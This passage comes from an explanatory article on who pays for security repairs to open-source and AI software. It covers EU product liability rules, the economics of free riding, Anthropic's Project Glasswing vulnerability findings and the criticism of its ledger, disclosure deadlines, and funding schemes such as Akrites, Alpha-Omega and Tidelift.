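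The Biden administration's 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy proposed a law to stop software companies with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract. It would have placed responsibility on the companies best able to prevent harm, rather than on the open-source developer whose component ends up in a commercial product. Companies that followed secure development practices would have had a safe harbour from liability.

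Congress has not passed such a law, and the Trump administration has been reducing security requirements for software suppliers. In June 2025 it dropped a plan to make federal contractors submit machine-readable evidence of secure development. In January 2026 the White House budget office ended the general requirement for agencies to collect suppliers' security attestations, though agencies may still ask for them. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the administration promises to reduce the cost of complying with regulation.

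### Whether the final vendor should pay

Neither the EU Directive nor the 2023 American proposal would make the volunteer pay, but they treat a careful vendor differently. Suppose Larkfield had checked the server every month, and an attacker used a flaw before anyone had reported it. The American proposal's safe harbour could protect Larkfield, leaving the shopper to bear the loss. Under the Directive, Larkfield would probably pay.

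According to Recital 2, liability without fault is the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly. Larkfield chose the server, earns money from the assistant and can include the cost of insurance in the assistant's price. The shopper doesn't know that the server exists. Liability also gives Larkfield a reason to check whether anyone still maintains a free component before building on it.

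The main objection is cost, especially for small companies. The protection for small software suppliers covers those who sell components, but not small final vendors. The new rules also remove the old €500 threshold for property damage and the financial caps on liability, according to Eversheds Sutherland. If an attack on Larkfield destroyed 10,000 shoppers' files and each spent €60 restoring them, the claims would total €600,000, which might bankrupt a company with ten employees. Every EU country now has to let consumers bring such claims collectively. The Directive allows national compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies but doesn't require them.

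Cautious vendors might also use less free software and buy components or write their own instead, because a paid supplier can share the cost of compensation and the developer of a free library can't. Buying could help pay for maintenance. But if Larkfield wrote its own server, it would face the same liability, and the code might well contain more flaws because fewer people would check it. There is no evidence yet of how companies will respond. The European Commission must report on the Directive's costs and benefits, and on the availability of insurance, by December 2030.

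The benefits and drawbacks may both be smaller than this debate suggests, because the Directive excludes much of the harm that attackers do through neglected software. In the attacks on exposed Ray clusters, for example, the operators' computing bills were business losses, and recital 20 distinguishes data leaks from destroyed data. However long the companies had left the clusters open, they would owe nothing under the Directive unless such an attack also injured someone or destroyed private property or files.

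## Project Glasswing and other attempts to pay for maintenance

EU law can make Larkfield repair its own copy of the archived server and compensate some of the people it harms, but it provides no money for a shared repair that every user of the server could install. Foundations, governments and companies have tried several ways to fund such repairs. In 2026 AI companies became major funders, partly because their models were finding flaws much faster than maintainers could fix them.

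### Why no single user pays

Suppose 20 companies run the archived server and somebody finds a flaw in it. Repairing the flaw and publishing the new version would cost €50,000, and without the repair each company expects to lose €10,000. The repair is worth making, because it would prevent €200,000 in total losses. But a company that paid for it alone would spend €50,000 to save itself €10,000.

If all 20 shared the cost, each would pay 2.50 and be 7.50 better off. Any one of them would do better still by letting the other 19 pay, because a repair to free software is available to everyone. Economists call this free riding. If every company waits for the others, nobody pays and they lose 200 in total. They would also struggle to agree to share the cost, because companies that download the same server seldom know about one another.

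Several things can change the result:

| What changes | Who pays | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One large user would lose 60 instead of 10 | That user | It spends 50 to save 60, and the other 19 pay nothing |
| All 20 companies commit to a fund | Everyone, 2.50 each | Each gains 7.50, but would gain 10 by staying out |
| A law fines each company 60 if it leaves its own product unrepaired | Each company, 50 | 20 separate repairs, costing 1,000 in total |
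| The server's publisher would lose 60 in sales if customers heard of the flaw | The publisher | It spends 50 to save 60 |

The legal duty gets the flaw repaired, but at 20 times the necessary cost. It gives the companies a much stronger reason to pool their money, since each now compares paying 2.50 towards a shared repair with paying 50 for its own. Concern for reputation only motivates a publisher that still has something to sell, and the two students who made Larkfield's dataset have nothing to sell.

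Cheaper repairs would help too. If an AI model cut the cost of the repair from 50 to 8, any one of the 20 companies would gain by paying for it alone. This is part of the case for giving maintainers access to strong models.

### What Glasswing gives, and to whom

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws, and Anthropic wanted these organisations to repair their software before attackers had similar models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 11 launch partners besides Anthropic. They include the cloud providers Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

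Anthropic committed up to $100 million in model usage credits and $4 million in donations. Of the donations, $2.5 million went to OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation fund for the security of critical open-source projects, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation, according to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*. Apache is spending its share on build systems, security processes and other services for its projects, which include Log4j. In August Anthropic added $35 million in credits, the Defender Advantage Fund, for organisations that help maintainers secure their software (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026)).

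Credits are less useful to a volunteer than cash because they pay for a model to search code and draft a patch, but not for the time the volunteer spends checking the patch.

Companies that used the models on their own software fixed many vulnerabilities. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Customers of Anthropic's code-scanning product patched more than 2,100 in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. The calculation would predict this, because a company that owns the code bears the loss and can also publish the repair.

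CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that, according to Anthropic, partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Outsiders can't check that figure, which comes from a survey of some of the partners, but they can check more of Anthropic's work with free software.

### From a finding to a repair

Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself by May. When a model reports a possible flaw, one of six outside security firms tries to reproduce it, judges how severe it is and writes a report for the maintainer. Anthropic also sends some findings to maintainers without this check, often because they have asked for everything. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

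| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 3,225 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The 5,087 reports went to 680 projects, and maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the reports. Some of the other 1,452 may have gone to abandoned projects, but some maintainers were probably busy or had only recently received them.

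In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Many reports were recent, some maintainers had fixed flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic's reports were adding to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem". Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

### The argument over the ledger

Anthropic also publishes a ledger with one entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has been counting the entries. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Garrity found 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. Another 193 were waiting to be reported, 1,654 were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. The magazine says the 4,866 reported flaws are almost 13% of the valid entries, but they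 are 92% of the valid entries and 13% of all 37,966 findings.

Garrity concluded that Glasswing was overwhelming maintainers with "underwhelming findings". Anthropic had not replied to the magazine by publication, but its own pages answer part of the criticism.

The number of flaws repaired through Project Glasswing is either 217 or 629, depending on how repairs are counted. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the larger figure includes every reported flaw for which a maintainer has since released a fix, whether or not the maintainer answered the report. The increase since September also depends on the method. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 15 new fixes between early September and November. But Garrity noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that Anthropic's dashboard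 showed 421 patches in September, so the larger count grew by 208.

Garrity also asked how Anthropic could claim that 94.2% of its findings were real when so many were duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the percentage includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainer doesn't intend to fix. The percentage covers only the findings that outside firms reviewed, about 17% of the total. When Anthropic found that many of its reports were duplicates, it removed them from its count, which was lower in November than in October.

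Even by Anthropic's count, maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws reported to them. That is up from 6% in June, when Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026) listed 97 patches for 1,596 reports. The percentage is hard to interpret, though, because more than half of the November reports had not been through outside review and some may not describe real flaws.

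The more serious criticism concerns the effect on maintainers. In October Anthropic started OSS Scanner, a free service that sends the model's reports straight to projects that sign up, which then have to check the findings themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a file transfer tool built into a huge number of products, said in November that he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 published, 19 described no vulnerability, six described minor ones and nine were still waiting for assessment. According to Cornelißen, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public since late October because of the number arriving from all sources.

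Other maintainers have had better results. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said Anthropic's reports were "as good and sometimes better than what we get from people" (Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026)). Penetration testers checked 97 findings that an early version of the scanner had rated high or critical and judged only one invalid, though 11 were duplicates. Those findings came from 48 projects, while curl is a single project that experts have examined for decades. A maintainer may also reject a real bug because no attacker could reach it.

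The models tend to overrate severity. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high and the maintainers 51.3%, according to Garrity. This matters to the calculation above because a repair can cost more than the loss it prevents. If each of the 20 companies would lose only 2 from a flaw, the total loss is 40, and a repair costing 50 isn't worth making. Garrity found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. Most of the flaws may be unimportant, or maintainers may have fixed them in time.

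VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it benefits from the attention. Cornelißen, who also runs a small AI scanning project that checks each finding before reporting it, says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. Those findings come from only 15 projects, so the result doesn't show that Anthropic could do the same across 680.

### When nobody answers

A project with no maintainer can't use OSS Scanner, because a project's core maintainers have to apply for it. Anthropic can still scan the code and send a report, and its policy sets out what happens if nobody replies.

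Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic aims to pass an unanswered report to an outside coordinator after 15 days. It then publishes the flaw after a deadline of 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others. These times apply to reports sent from 1 January 2027. For earlier reports, the deadline is 90 days and Anthropic turns to a coordinator after 30, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026).

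Suppose Anthropic's model finds a serious flaw in Larkfield's archived server and Anthropic emails the cloud firm on 4 January 2027. If the firm doesn't answer, Anthropic sends the report to a coordinator on 19 January. The coordinator may find a former employee who can unarchive the project. Otherwise Anthropic publishes the flaw on 3 February. Anthropic includes a proposed patch with its reports when it has one, so Larkfield might be able to start from that instead of writing its own.

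Keeping an unrepaired flaw secret protects users less than it used to, which strengthens the case for publishing it. Anthropic argues that if one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, is shortening its patch deadlines for similar reasons. But shorter deadlines may lead maintainers to abandon more projects. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who warned in response to Google's policy that maintainers "are just going to burn out and give up".

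Akrites, which the Linux Foundation launched in June 2026, is the only arrangement discussed here that promises to take over abandoned software. Its members, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI, pool engineers to handle flaws in widely used open-source packages. The Linux Foundation (2026) says that if a critical package has no active maintainer, Akrites will act as "maintainer of last resort" and repair the latest version.

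Poireault (2026) reports in *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* that each Akrites member has to lend between one and 10 engineers and pay a fee. The project has just over 20 founding members, so they would supply roughly 20 to 200 engineers. Its platform was due to open in September. By August the project had received thousands of reports, an estimated 30% of them duplicates, and Poireault names no package that it had taken over by then.

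TorchServe might qualify for Akrites. Help Net Security's *Critical open-source projects get a new security framework* (2026) lists AI infrastructure among the sectors Akrites covers, and Amazon, which helped develop TorchServe, is a member. But the members would have to agree that TorchServe is critical, and a company running an old version would still have to upgrade to the latest one. Sarathi-Serve, a research prototype with few known users, is unlikely to qualify.

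### Other ways to pay maintainers

Alpha-Omega gives grants funded by companies that depend on free software. In March 2026 Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF to help maintainers handle reports of security flaws. If an engineer costs $150,000 a year, that would pay for about 83 engineers for one year, or one for every eight projects that had received reports from Anthropic by November. The donors are few and large, so they can reach a deal more easily than 20 strangers could.

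Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency avoids free riding by using federal tax money to pay developers for agreed work on software that many other programs depend on. By the end of 2024 it had put more than €20 million into about 60 projects, including Log4j. Its contracts can pay for work that volunteers put off, such as replacing an unsafe component, but the payments end with the contract.

Tidelift, an American company that the code-analysis firm Sonar agreed to buy in December 2024, charges companies a subscription fee and passes part of it to the maintainers of packages they use. In return, the maintainers agree to follow certain security practices and keep the packages in good order. Subscribers get a service that others don't, which gives them a reason to pay. In Tidelift's 2024 survey, paid maintainers were 55% more likely than unpaid ones to follow critical security and maintenance practices.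 Tidelift had an interest in that result, and well-run projects may attract more money. This arrangement also requires a maintainer who is willing to sign, so it can prevent a project from being abandoned more easily than it can revive one.

Employers pay for much of the work on model servers. Red Hat bought Neural Magic, a major contributor to vLLM, and sells an inference server based on vLLM. In January 2026 some of vLLM's creators announced a company, Inferact, with $150 million from investors. These companies resemble the large user in the table, since their products would suffer if vLLM were poorly maintained. They also decide what is worth repairing. vLLM's maintainers did not fix the flaw in their old engine and instead moved users to the new one. Employers can also lose interest, as they did with TorchServe and Text Generation Inference.

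| Arrangement | Amount | Who receives it | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing | Up to $100 million in credits, $4 million in donations | Partners, open-source foundations | 629 patches after Anthropic's own reports |
| Pooled grants of March 2026 | $12.5 million | Maintainers, through Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF | Atlantic Council gives no count of repairs |
| Sovereign Tech Agency | More than €20 million by the end of 2024 | Developers of shared software | Agreed work on about 60 projects |
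| Tidelift | Depends on subscriptions | Maintainers who accept its terms | Better security practices, in its own survey |
| Employers | Salaries | Staff who work on vLLM | Regular releases, but no repair for the old engine |

The evidence in the last column isn't enough to rank these funding efforts. Tidelift measured practices and Anthropic counts patches, but neither measure can show what maintainers would have done without the money. The Atlantic Council suggests using measurements such as OpenSSF's Scorecard to study how funding affects projects. That would be better than counting grants, though Scorecard gave TorchServe full marks for its security policy even though the policy was outdated.

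### Money for models and datasets

The funds described so far pay for work on code. Akrites covers packages and libraries, and Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund covers open-source projects and pays for scanning and patching their software. A model trained by a research group that has since closed doesn't obviously fit either fund, and a scan for coding errors would not find a wrong label in a dataset.

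The US National Science Foundation's POSE programme, which began in 2022, defined open-source work more broadly, accepting models and data platforms as well as software. It offered grants of up to $1.5 million over two years to build an organisation around an existing project, so applicants needed a team willing to run it. It didn't offer grants for correcting faults in models whose makers had left.

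A grant to correct the labels in Larkfield's dataset, perhaps a day or two of work, would pay for only the shared part of the repair. A company using a repaired server only has to install and test it, but 20 companies that had trained classifiers on the old labels would each have to retrain and test their own.
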